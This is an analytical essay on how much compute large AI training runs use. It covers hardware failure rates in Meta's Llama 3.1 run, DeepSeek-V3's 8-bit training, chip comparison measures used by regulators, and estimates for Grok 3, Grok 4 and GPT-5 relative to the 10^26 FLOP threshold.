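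Meta logged 466 interruptions during 54 days of the run. Of these, 47 were planned, mostly for maintenance, and 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Automatic systems handled nearly all the unexpected ones, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. If Meta lost 10% of the time, the most its figure for useful time allows, the average interruption took up about 17 minutes.

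The 54 days were only part of the run. The GPU-hours on the model card correspond to 78 days on 16,384 chips, and 54 days at 400 TFLOP/s per chip would yield only 3.1×10^25 FLOP even without interruptions.

Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the 419 unexpected stops, and faults in the GPUs' main memory caused 72. Meta gives the share for faulty GPUs as 30.1%, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) repeats that figure, but 148 of 419 is 35%. The counts for all the causes add up to 419, so the percentage is probably the mistake. If so, GPU faults of all kinds caused 64% of the stops, not the 58.7% that Meta states.

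Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* derives a general failure rate from this log. Meta's chips ran for about 21 million H100-hours during the 54 days, with one failure per 50,000 H100-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 16,384 chips has a failure about every three hours, and a cluster of 100,000 has one every 30 minutes.

Interruption rates have been quite different on other clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, compared with 3.8 unexpected interruptions for the Llama run. With eight chips to a server, the later rate is one interruption per 83,000 chip-hours. The job spent 95 to 97% of its time on useful training, more than the Llama run did with half as many chips. *TrainMover* cites a much higher failure rate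 from Meta, one every 7.9 hours for a job on only 1,024 GPUs, or one per 8,000 chip-hours.

Evidence on whether newer chips are more reliable is mixed. *Leto* (2026) cites a production study that found 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per H100 as per A100, perhaps because the H100 has more memory. But *TrainMover* cites a report that the H100 runs twice as long between failures. Both can be true, since memory errors are only one cause of failure.

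### Do failures limit the size of a cluster?

Epoch AI says that they don't. Its argument turns on checkpointing, the regular saving of the model's state. Saving often costs time, but saving rarely means repeating more work after a failure. Epoch AI writes the share of time lost as:

**L = c/t + g × λ × t/2**

Here c is the time to save, t is the interval between saves, g is the number of chips and λ is the failure rate per chip. On average a failure comes halfway through an interval, hence the t/2. For Llama 3.1 405B, writing 4,860 gigabytes at Meta's storage speed of 2 terabytes a second takes about 2.4 seconds. The best interval is about four minutes and the loss is 2.1%, half from saving and half from repeating work.

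By this reasoning, a cluster reaches its maximum size when saving the training state takes as long as the average time between failures. Epoch AI estimates this limit at about 70 million GPUs for a model of Llama's size, or about 560 million if chips save their state in other chips' memory instead of in storage. A developer with that many chips would train a larger model, which raises the limit into the billions. Epoch AI also calculates that 480 spare servers are enough to keep broken ones from holding up a run on a million GPUs, even if each replacement takes a day.

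But the formula leaves out the time it takes to restart, even though Epoch AI lists recovery as part of the time lost to a failure and estimates that reloading Llama's saved state takes about five minutes. Adding five minutes per failure raises the loss for the Llama run from 2.1% to nearly 5%. If a restart takes ten minutes, a cluster of 100,000 H100s loses a third of its time at Epoch AI's failure rate. At 300,000 H100s, a restart takes as long as the average time between failures. Epoch AI finds that failures become critical at 70 million GPUs, more than 200 times as many.

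Salpekar and colleagues measured a restart time of ten minutes on about 98,000 H100s, after a lot of work to shorten it. The chips have to set up their connections again, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Finding a replacement for a broken chip can take up to five minutes unless spares are ready. The first training step after a restart also takes several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. *Leto* reports that 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance needed no replacement, so better software could skip the search in those cases, but the other steps would remain.

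Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. If each failure stops the whole cluster for ten minutes, eight of every 18 minutes are left for training, or 44%. This rough figure ignores the time spent repeating work done since the last save, which would lower it, and assumes evenly spaced failures. If failures came at random, some would occur during a restart already under way, and the useful share would be about 57%. The expected failure rate is also much higher than Meta's 32,000-GPU job suggests. At that job's rate, a 100,000-GPU cluster would fail every 50 minutes and have a useful share of about 80%. The larger cluster was spread over several buildings and may have been less reliable, but Salpekar and colleagues do not establish this.

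They divided the cluster into 12 groups of 8,192 H100s, each training its own copy of the model, so that a chip failure stops only one group. That group restarts while the other 11 continue. When it returns, it downloads the current weights from the others and contributes nothing to one step, after which it is back in sync.

Meta tested this once at full scale by deliberately shutting down a group of chips. The chips ran at about 450 TFLOP/s before the failure, during the repair and after it. Meta estimated a useful share of 80%, counting three minutes of standstill and seven minutes at eleven-twelfths of full capacity per failure. In the test, the failure stopped all the groups for about three minutes, and the group's return stopped them for another 100 seconds. The 80% therefore seems to depend on fixes to two faults that Meta found and says it has since corrected. With the measured standstill,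 the share would be about 72%.

Epoch AI is right that saving training progress does not limit clusters at any realistic size, but its broader conclusion about failures holds only for developers who can repair part of a cluster while the rest keeps training. Meta did this on 98,000 GPUs, but only in a short test. In separate tests of small models on 256 GPUs, it found no lasting harm to the finished models.

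### Scaling the run to 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP

At Llama's average of 342 TFLOP/s per GPU, a 100-day run needs about 33,800 H100s for 10^26 FLOP and 338,000 for 10^27. The 10^26 run is plausible because Meta's 32,000-GPU job was nearly as large and lost only 3 to 5% of its time. The 10^27 run is more than three times the size of Meta's test, and several things would have to go right to keep utilisation near 35%.

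The model and the batch would have to grow with the cluster. If a developer trained Llama 3.1 405B on 338,000 chips with the same batch of 16 million tokens, there would be about 2,600 copies of the model. Each would get about 6,000 tokens per step, less than one of the 8,192-token passages Meta used, and the chips would spend most of their time exchanging gradients. Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs avoided this by training a model with several trillion parameters, which probably partly explains why its chips ran faster than the ones that trained Llama.

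The network would also have to scale. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta prepared for clusters that no longer fit in one building. Messages between buildings take 30 times as long as messages within a rack, so Meta raised the bandwidth between its groups of chips from a seventh of full speed to about a third. It also rewrote the software that connects the chips, which cut training startup time by up to a factor of 11 on 96,000 GPUs.

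Swings in power use are another constraint. When all the chips pause at once, consumption drops abruptly, and during Llama's training the swings already reached tens of megawatts. On the 98,000-GPU cluster, Meta smoothed the swings with a system that initially added 45 seconds to every pause.

Above all, failures would have to waste much less time. The table applies Llama's throughput and Epoch AI's failure rate to 100-day runs. The last column gives the average stoppage per failure at which a run would lose a tenth of its time.

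| Training compute | H100-hours | H100s for 100 days | Time between failures | Standstill that costs 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 8.1 million | 3,380 | 15 hours | 89 minutes |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 million | 33,800 | 89 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 10^27 FLOP | 810 million | 338,000 | 9 minutes | 53 seconds |

Even the three minutes that Meta expects from its new method is more than three times the limit for the 10^27 run. At the failure rate Meta expects for 100,000 GPUs, the limit would be about 32 seconds. Using fewer chips for longer could avoid the problem, but 100,000 H100s would need 338 days to reach 10^27 FLOP at Llama's average speed.

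## DeepSeek-V3: 8-bit training on 2,048 H800s

FP8 would halve the chip counts in the worked examples if training could use all of the doubled peak speed. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic for its V3 language model in FP8. Its chips achieved about 340 TFLOP/s each, the same as the H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B in 16-bit numbers. Pre-training still took only 2.66 million GPU-hours, which is very few for a model of V3's quality and less than a tenth of Meta's total, because V3 uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token.

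DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for about 54 days. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports that the H800 is slower in 64-bit arithmetic, which hardly matters for AI, and that its links to other chips in the same server carry 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. The paper's utilisation figures imply a BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s, the same as the H100's.

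### Counting a model that uses 37 of its 671 billion parameters

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Nearly all of its 61 layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, plus one more that handles every token. For each token, a gate picks 8 of the 256, and the other 248 do no arithmetic. Of V3's 671 billion parameters, only 37 billion are therefore active for any one token. DeepSeek pre-trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives:

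6 × 37×10^9 × 14.8×10^12 = 3.3×10^24 FLOP

Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0×10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high. It would place V3 above Llama 3.1 405B and far above the EU's threshold, when V3 is actually at about a third of the threshold. DeepSeek's own tests rank V3's base model ahead of Llama's, so if those tests are right, the weaker of the two models is the one above the threshold.

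The formula is somewhat less accurate for V3 than for Llama. Zhao and colleagues put training at 250 billion FLOP per token, 13% more than the formula's 222 billion. The difference comes from the attention step, in which the model compares each token with the tokens before it. These comparisons fill half of a square table. Zhao and colleagues get 385 TFLOP/s per chip when they count only that half and 432 when they count the whole table. At the cluster's measured pace of 273 billion tokens a day, these speeds correspond to 250 and 280 billion FLOP per token, so each half takes about 30 billion. Subtracting the half that the model needs leaves 220 billion, almost exactly the formula's figure. Attention takes the same amount of compute however few experts are active, so it makes up a larger share of the work in a mixture-of-experts model.

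| Operations counted | FLOP per token | Whole run (FLOP) | TFLOP/s per H800 | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 per active parameter | 222 billion | 3.3×10^24 | 343 | 35% | 17% |
| Adding the half of the attention table in use | 250 billion | 3.7×10^24 | 385 | 39% | 19% |
| Adding the whole attention table | 280 billion | 4.1×10^24 | 432 | 44% | 22% |

The first row is calculated the same way as the 342 TFLOP/s for Llama's whole run, but its chip-hours may be too low. DeepSeek gives 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens comes to exactly the published 2,664,000. The cluster's measured pace gives almost the same total, which leaves no room for stoppages. DeepSeek may have multiplied a steady speed by the number of tokens instead of logging elapsed time. If the run lost 5% of its time, the chips averaged 326 TFLOP/s.

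The formula of six operations per parameter per token undercounts compute when texts are long. After pre-training on passages of about 4,000 tokens, DeepSeek ran 1,000 steps on passages eight times as long and 1,000 more on passages 32 times as long. These steps covered about 126 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pre-training total, but took 119,000 GPU-hours, five times as many per token as pre-training. The formula implies that the chips ran at only 65 TFLOP/s. If attention compute per token grows in proportion to passage length, the true count is about 10^23 FLOP and the speed about 240 TFLOP/s. This stage adds little to V3's total, but an estimate for a model pre-trained mainly on long texts would need to include the extra attention compute.

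### How FP8 training works

The version of FP8 that DeepSeek used has one bit for the sign, four for the size and three for the digits. Between 1 and 2 it can represent only multiples of 0.125, so 1.3 becomes 1.25. Its range is also narrow, so developers multiply numbers by a scaling factor before rounding them, chosen so that the largest one just fits, and undo the scaling afterwards. If a whole matrix shared one factor, a single extreme value would push many of the ordinary ones towards zero.

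DeepSeek avoided this by giving each small group of numbers its own factor. A training step then goes as follows:

1. The chips keep the master copy of the weights in FP32, because the updates are often too small to register in a coarser format.
2. Before each large matrix multiplication, the software divides the weights into blocks of 128 by 128 and the intermediate results (activations) into strips of 128. It finds the largest value in each group, sets the scaling factor and rounds the group to FP8.
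3. The chip's matrix units multiply the FP8 numbers and add up the products. On the H800 these running sums keep only about 14 bits, and in DeepSeek's test on sums of 4,096 products the error reached nearly 2%.
4. To limit this error, the software moves the partial sum to the chip's general-purpose cores after every 128 products, applies the scaling factors and continues adding in FP32.
5. The result leaves the multiplication in BF16 or FP32. The backward pass repeats the procedure for its own two multiplications, and the corrections go into the FP32 master copy.

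DeepSeek kept several parts of V3 in BF16 or FP32 instead of FP8: the tables that turn tokens into vectors, the final layer that predicts the next token, the gates that choose experts, the normalisation steps and the attention comparisons. The running averages that guide the weight updates are in BF16.

Training in FP8 seems to reduce quality only slightly. DeepSeek trained two smaller mixture-of-experts models, with 16 and 230 billion parameters, and the FP8 versions ended with errors within 0.25% of the BF16 versions. *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025) reports a gap of under 0.1% for another 16-billion-parameter model after a trillion tokens, and *FP8-Flow-MoE* (2025) shows nearly identical error curves over 200 billion tokens. All of these models are much smaller than V3, which DeepSeek trained only once, so the only evidence at full size is that the finished model turned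 out well.

### Why twice the peak did not mean twice the speed

DeepSeek kept attention and the final layer in BF16, which is the first limit on the speedup from 8-bit training. These parts account for about 14% of V3's operations, so even a perfect chip would run the mix of 8-bit and BF16 operations only 1.75 times as fast as it would run everything in BF16.

Communication takes another share. DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, so each token must be sent to the chips that hold its experts, and the results must be sent back. In V3 this takes about as long as the arithmetic. DeepSeek avoided most of the delay by having the chips compute on one batch while they exchange data for another, and it sent each token to at most four servers. But the exchange still occupies up to 20 of the H800's 132 processor blocks, whose matrix units are idle during that time.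 Meta split each layer's arithmetic among the chips of a server, but the H800's slower links ruled this out for DeepSeek.

DeepSeek also used an assembly line like Meta's. It fed batches in from both ends to reduce idle time, but in Zhao and colleagues' step timings the line is still idle for 2.06 of every 19.93 seconds.

The table applies these three losses in turn. The calculation is rough and assumes that they simply multiply.

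| Speed per H800 | TFLOP/s |
|---|---|
| FP8 peak | 1,979 |
| With attention and the final layer in BF16 | 1,730 |
| With 20 of 132 processor blocks busy communicating | 1,470 |
| With 10% idle time in the assembly line | 1,320 |
| Measured, counting attention | 385 |

The last step is by far the largest, and DeepSeek has not published a breakdown of it. Much of it is probably memory traffic. To convert a strip of activations, the chip reads it from memory in BF16, writes it back in FP8 and then reads it again for the multiplication. The backward pass needs the same numbers in a different order, so the chip reads, unscales, rearranges, rescales and stores them again. Moving partial sums between the matrix units and the general-purpose cores also takes time. DeepSeek asks chip makers to build these steps into the hardware, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips support scaling in small groups.

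DeepSeek doesn't report a speed for V3 in BF16, so how much FP8 helped is unknown. The speedups measured on smaller models are well short of double. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes training small models on RTX 5090 gaming cards with 72% of the computation in FP8. That share limits the speedup to 1.56 times, and the measured speedup at 1.7 billion parameters was 1.36 times. *LLMQ* (2025), which also covers consumer cards, reports a speedup of about 1.5 times for sufficiently large models and attributes the shortfall to format conversions and the steps that stay in 16 bits.

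If FP8 made V3's training 1.36 to 1.5 times faster, its chips would have run at about 260 to 280 TFLOP/s in BF16, or 26 to 29% of peak. Llama's chips ran at about 40%. If that guess is right, FP8 roughly made up for the extra communication of a mixture-of-experts model on chips with slow links.

### Three ways to compare chips

The EU's rules count operations in all number formats equally, so a chip's capacity under them depends on the format used for training. An H100 equals 3.2 A100s if both train in BF16, but 6.3 on paper if the H100 trains in FP8 and the A100, which does not support FP8, stays in BF16.

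American export controls use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the format. For an H100 this gives 989 × 16 = 15,824 in BF16 and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 in FP8. The two results are nearly the same because halving the bits doubles the speed.

Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. It chose 8 bits because it understands that leading laboratories now widely use such formats for both training and running models. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) describes 8-bit training as still in early adoption in 2025, but the data it cites cover published models, and the leading laboratories rarely publish their formats. For chips without FP8, Epoch AI accepts ratings for 8-bit integers (INT8). Nvidia rates the A100 at 624 trillion INT8 operations a second.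 *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) likewise gives Huawei's Ascend 910B an INT8 rating of twice its usual 16-bit figure of 320 TFLOP/s. These speeds are notional for training, because a developer could hardly train a large model in INT8.

The table compares three Nvidia chips, with ratios to the H100 in brackets. The B200's figures come from the Institute for Progress's numbers for an eight-chip server.

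| Measure | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 peak, TFLOP/s | 312 (0.32) | 989 (1) | 2,250 (2.3) |
| Peak in the fastest floating-point format, TFLOP/s | 312 in BF16 (0.16) | 1,979 in FP8 (1) | 9,000 in FP4 (4.5) |
| TPP | 4,992 (0.32) | 15,832 (1) | 36,000 (2.3) |
| 8-bit H100-equivalents | 0.32 | 1 | 2.3 |

The three chips rank in the same order on every measure, but the ratios between them differ, so the choice of measure can change which of two fleets ranks higher. By TPP, 20,000 A100s equal about 6,300 H100s, more than a cluster of 5,000 H100s. If the EU's equal counting is applied to each chip's fastest format, they equal only about 3,150 H100s, fewer than the cluster has.

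TPP and H100-equivalents usually agree, but they differ for the B300, a later Blackwell chip with the same FP8 speed as the B200 and 1.5 times its FP4 speed. Both chips therefore count as 2.3 H100s by Epoch AI's measure, but the B300 counts as 3.4 by TPP. The Institute for Progress considers TPP misleading in such cases because developers can't yet use the extra FP4 speed for most training.

FP8 training runs support the smaller estimate of the gap between the A100 and the H100. At 35% utilisation an A100 achieves 109 TFLOP/s, and V3 achieved 343 per H800, so an H800 was worth about 3.1 A100s. That is close to the 3.2 given by TPP and Epoch AI's measure, and half the 6.3 given by counting 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally. All three measures leave out the links between chips, so they rate an H800 the same as an H100.

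### Does 340 TFLOP/s hold for later runs?

No developer seems to have published GPU-hours for a later 8-bit mixture-of-experts run of this size. The closest figure is from Meta, which reported in 2025 that it had pre-trained Llama 4 Behemoth in FP8 on 32,000 GPUs at 390 TFLOP/s each. The GPUs were probably H100s, in which case this is 39% of their BF16 peak and 20% of their FP8 peak.

According to the personal website page *llama 4*, Behemoth had 2 trillion parameters, of which 288 billion were active for each token, and its training data was more than 30 trillion tokens. A run over 30 trillion tokens would take 5.2×10^25 FLOP, which at Meta's speed is 37 million GPU-hours, or 48 days on the whole cluster. Meta may never have finished the run, since according to the same page the model was a failure that Meta aborted before release. The speed is still useful evidence about the chips, because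 Meta used nearly 16 times as many as DeepSeek and got almost the same speed per chip as the 385 TFLOP/s that DeepSeek's engineers measured.

Both figures probably exclude downtime. If a run is down 10% of the time, 390 TFLOP/s falls to an average of about 350, so 340 is a reasonable average for planning a large run on this generation of chips.

Small runs can be much faster per chip. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that training runs on 128 H100s averaged 558 TFLOP/s per chip, or 56% of BF16 peak. It also cites a practical ceiling of about 795 TFLOP/s for matrix multiplication in BF16. The figure of 340 TFLOP/s is therefore due more to spreading a large model over thousands of chips than to any limit of the chip itself.

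Patel and Nishball claim that leading laboratories reach 35% of the FP8 peak. That would be 693 TFLOP/s per chip, nearly twice what DeepSeek and Meta report for their FP8 runs. The leading laboratories may have better software, but none has published figures that would confirm it. Clark's estimate of $10.4 million for 10^25 FLOP looks too low, because the same hourly price gives about $16 million at DeepSeek's speed.

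The table gives the chip counts for each speed. Its last three columns assume a run of 100 days.

| Basis | TFLOP/s per chip | Chip-hours per 10^25 FLOP | Chips for 10^25 | Chips for 10^26 | Chips for 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3, 6 operations per active parameter | 343 | 8.1 million | 3,380 | 33,800 | 338,000 |
| V3, counting attention | 385 | 7.2 million | 3,010 | 30,100 | 301,000 |
| Behemoth, while running | 390 | 7.1 million | 2,970 | 29,700 | 297,000 |

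At 343 TFLOP/s per chip, DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would need 165 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and four and a half years to reach 10^26. Zhao and colleagues designed the cluster's network for up to 16,384 chips, which could reach 10^26 in about 206 days if each chip ran at the same speed. They write that policy and regulatory constraints limited the cluster to just over two thousand chips.

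## Grok 3 and Colossus: above 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 or more H100s

Meta and DeepSeek published chip-hours for their training runs. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said much less about how it trained Grok 3, a language model released in February 2025. It did talk freely about Colossus, the cluster it used, so outsiders have estimated the run's compute from the number of chips, the dates and an assumed speed per chip. Grok 3 was the first model above 10^26 FLOP in the dataset behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

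### Working back from 4.6×10^26 FLOP

Epoch AI puts Grok 3's training compute at 4.6×10^26 FLOP, about 12 times that of Llama 3.1 405B. The estimate is based on the training time, the hardware xAI had, and public statements by xAI and Musk. Epoch AI rates it "high-precision".

At about 340 TFLOP/s per H100, the speed Meta and DeepSeek achieved, a run of this size takes about 375 million GPU-hours, or 156 days on 100,000 chips and 78 days on 200,000. xAI launched Colossus with 100,000 H100s in September 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025), and finished pre-training early in January 2025, according to the notes in *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*. That left only about 125 days, or 300 million GPU-hours if every chip ran the whole time. The second 100,000 chips probably came too late to help much, since Tom's Hardware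 described the expansion as still to come when Musk announced the end of pre-training.

Smartprix's *xAI Announces Grok 3 AI Model Trained With 200 Million GPU-Hours* attributes the GPU-hours figure to xAI, and R&D World describes it as reported. That total would easily fit the dates, since it equals 83 days on 100,000 chips. But performing 4.6×10^26 FLOP in 200 million GPU-hours requires 639 TFLOP/s per chip, which is 65% of the H100's peak in BF16 or 32% of its peak in FP8. No published run on thousands of H100s comes close to 65% in BF16.

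When Epoch AI doesn't know the number format, it usually uses the 16-bit (BF16) peak, but it probably didn't for Grok 3. Scaling up from Grok 3, it estimated that the next model, Grok 4, took 246 million H100-hours. If Grok 3 took fewer hours than that, its chips must have averaged more than 519 TFLOP/s, over half the BF16 peak, to reach 4.6×10^26 FLOP. The estimates are much more consistent if the chips trained in FP8 at about 30% of peak.

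Grok 3's compute can also be estimated from Grok 2's. SiliconANGLE reports that xAI researchers said Grok 3 took 10 to 15 times the compute of Grok 2, which Epoch AI puts at 3.0×10^25 FLOP. This gives 3.0 to 4.5×10^26 FLOP for Grok 3. It is weak confirmation, because the Grok 2 figure rests on the same kind of statements and xAI may have been comparing chip-hours rather than FLOP. xAI's launch post, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), gives the figure as "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models" without naming the models.

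| Basis for Grok 3 | TFLOP/s per H100 | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million GPU-hours at Llama's speed | 342 | 2.5×10^26 |
| 200 million GPU-hours at 40% of BF16 peak | 396 | 2.9×10^26 |
| 10 times Grok 2 | – | 3.0×10^26 |
| 100,000 chips for 125 days at Llama's speed | 342 | 3.7×10^26 |
| 15 times Grok 2 | – | 4.5×10^26 |
| Epoch AI's estimate | – | 4.6×10^26 |
| 200 million GPU-hours at 35% of FP8 peak | 693 | 5.0×10^26 |

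Epoch AI's estimate is near the top of a range that spans a factor of two, so the label "high-precision" seems generous. The uncertainty hardly matters for a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because with 200 million GPU-hours, Grok 3 would fall below it only if its chips averaged less than 139 TFLOP/s, or 14% of the BF16 peak.

Speeds that low do occur, but mostly when utilisation is measured across a whole fleet of chips rather than a single training run. The Information reported that xAI's model FLOP utilisation was around 11% when it had about 500,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to a person who had seen an internal memo. A researcher at a rival company called this appallingly low but said most of xAI's competitors find it difficult to pass 40%. The 11% covers the whole fleet over several weeks, including periods when chips sit partly idle while researchers study the results of one experiment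 before starting another. A single large pre-training run has no such gaps. Assuming a typical 35% utilisation for all 500,000 chips would overestimate the company's total compute by a factor of about three, and even the correct total would be a poor guide to how much went into one model.

### Why one cluster gets two totals

In June 2024, before Colossus opened, Patel and Nishball estimated that a 100,000-chip cluster could perform about 6×10^26 FLOP in 100 days. At that rate, Grok 3's 4.6×10^26 FLOP would take about 77 days. At the speed measured for Llama, the same cluster would perform only 3×10^26 FLOP in 100 days, and Grok 3 would take about 150 days.

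The factor of two comes from the number format. Patel and Nishball assume 35% of the FP8 peak, while Llama's 35% is of the BF16 peak, which is half as high. DeepSeek's chips ran no faster in FP8 than Llama's did in BF16. Patel and Nishball's assumption affects every training time they give, including their estimate that 100,000 H100s could train GPT-4 in about four days. At Llama's speed, it would take a little over seven.

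xAI may really have run faster than Meta and DeepSeek. Meta's own test on 98,000 GPUs reached about 450 TFLOP/s on a model of several trillion parameters, so Llama's speed is not a ceiling for a cluster of this size. At 450 TFLOP/s, 200 million hours would give 3.2×10^26 FLOP. That seems to me a more likely total for Grok 3 than 4.6×10^26, though someone with better information about xAI's number format could easily overturn it.

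### The cluster in Memphis

A 100,000-chip cluster needs about 150 MW, and Patel and Nishball wrote in 2024 that no existing data-centre building had that much power available for a new customer. Most companies planned to spread such clusters over several buildings on one campus. xAI converted an old factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and had the first 100,000 chips running in 122 days.

By March 2025 xAI had doubled the cluster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) ranks Colossus first among the 500 systems in its dataset, with 200,000 chips, a hardware cost of $7 billion and a power demand of about 300 MW. The chips were probably 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, which have more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed. Their combined peak is 2.0×10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit formats, so at 35% utilisation they would pass 10^26 FLOP in 17 days.

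The network is harder to scale than the number of chips. In a cluster this large, connecting every chip to every other at full speed would take four layers of switches, and the optical links between switches cost more the farther they reach. Links that reach 500 metres or more can cost 2.5 times as much as those that reach about 50 metres, and links for distances over two kilometres cost more than ten times as much. Patel and Nishball describe how designers save money by dividing the cluster into islands. One design has four islands of 24,576 H100s, with full bandwidth inside each island and a seventh of that between islands.

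Developers then fit the training job to the network, much as Meta did for Llama, so that only data exchanged between whole copies of the model crosses from one island to another. Colossus uses Nvidia's Spectrum-X, a version of Ethernet adapted for AI, according to ETCentric's *xAI Launches Grok 3 as Standalone and for X Premium+ Subs*.

Colossus became less useful for training as it grew. By September 2025 it also had about 30,000 GB200s, from the newer Blackwell generation (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025, *xAI's Colossus 2*). In May 2026 SpaceX, which by then controlled the site, leased all of it to Anthropic, which wanted the chips mainly to serve its users. *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* (Tom's Hardware) suggests the mixture of chips was one reason for the lease. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg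 report of delays and mismatched chips when SpaceX tried to link the site to its other data centres.

The slowest chips limit the speed of a training run, so adding up the peak speeds of a mixed fleet overstates how much compute it can provide to one run. The more than 220,000 GPUs in Colossus in 2026 were probably less useful for a single run than the 200,000 it had in 2025.

### Grok 4 and reinforcement learning

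For Grok 4, released in July 2025, xAI put much more compute into reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers to a problem, software scores them, and a training step makes the high-scoring answers more likely. *Grok 4* (2025) claims that xAI did this on its 200,000-GPU cluster "at pretraining scale", with over ten times the compute it had previously used for reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP in total and 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 51 days on all 200,000 chips. It puts the cost at about $490 million and the electricity use at 310 gigawatt-hours. That is 1.26 kilowatts per chip, or about 250 MW for the full cluster, which is consistent with the 300 MW that Pilz and colleagues give.

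These numbers are hard to reconcile with xAI's claim. Epoch AI's total for Grok 4 is less than 10% above its total for Grok 3, but if reinforcement learning had used as many operations as pre-training, Grok 4 should have come to about 9×10^26. Epoch AI warns that xAI's statements are often vague and that its own figures are very uncertain. The claim and the totals could be consistent if "scale" meant chips or chip-hours, because a chip performs far fewer useful operations per hour in reinforcement learning than in pre-training.

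Generating text keeps a chip's matrix units less busy than pre-training does. During pre-training, a model processes thousands of tokens of a text at once. When it generates an answer, it produces one token at a time, and the chip must read the weights from memory again for each one. Generating many answers together lets them share each read, but long answers fill the memory and limit how many a chip can handle. Chips may also sit idle while software runs code the model has written or checks its answers.

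As a rough example, suppose H100s reach 5% of their BF16 peak while a model generates an answer and 35% while it then trains on that answer. Generation takes 2 operations per active parameter and token, and training takes 6, so generation accounts for a quarter of the operations but 70% of the time. The average utilisation is then 14%, or 139 TFLOP/s per chip. At that speed, 200 million GPU-hours of reinforcement learning would add 1.0×10^26 FLOP, compared with 2.5×10^26 for the same hours of pre-training at Llama's speed.

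Now take a model that needs 10^26 FLOP in total, half of it in each phase. Pre-training takes 41 million GPU-hours and reinforcement learning takes 100 million. Finishing both in 100 days requires 58,700 H100s, compared with 33,800 for pre-training alone. An inspector who counted 58,700 chips and assumed Llama's speed throughout would estimate 1.7×10^26 FLOP, 74% too much. (xAI says it made its training six times as compute-efficient for Grok 4 through better infrastructure and algorithms. Better infrastructure would raise the utilisation, while better algorithms would get more capability from the same operations, and xAI does not separate the two.)

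Reinforcement learning also depends less on having all the chips in a single cluster. Servers that generate answers need to exchange little data with one another, so a developer can probably use chips for this that would be hard to combine in one pre-training run.

### GPT-5 and the smaller pre-training run

A developer can also use reinforcement learning to reduce total training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 was the first main model in OpenAI's series to use less training compute than its predecessor. If the old trend had continued, GPT-5's pre-training alone would have needed 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

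Epoch AI's explanation is that extra compute had begun to improve models more when spent after pre-training than during it. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on everything after it. The techniques behind reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, then made the later phase so productive that a developer could cut pre-training to about a tenth and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new kind of training matches one with $200 million of pre-training. OpenAI could have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks that, with Anthropic ahead in coding, OpenAI didn't have time for the extra testing and data this would have required.

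The claim covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5, because its spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The EU's rules leave out most of this research compute because they exclude failed experiments.

Epoch AI also expected the saving to be temporary. A developer can scale up a small reinforcement learning phase tenfold with little extra compute, but once that phase makes up a large part of the total, each further increase takes as much compute as an increase in pre-training would. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra but does not seem to have published a figure that would show whether the prediction was right.

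### How many models exceed 10^26 FLOP?

Few models have a public estimate above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, but only Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26. Grok 4 also has a public estimate above 10^26. Epoch AI puts Opus 4 at 1.5×10^26 FLOP but marks the figure as speculative and gives a range from 5×10^25 to 2×10^26, so the model may be below 10^26.

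The true number is almost certainly higher. For many closed models, Epoch AI has no hardware data and infers the compute from benchmark scores. These estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. Epoch AI does not use this method for reasoning models, so its list has no figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

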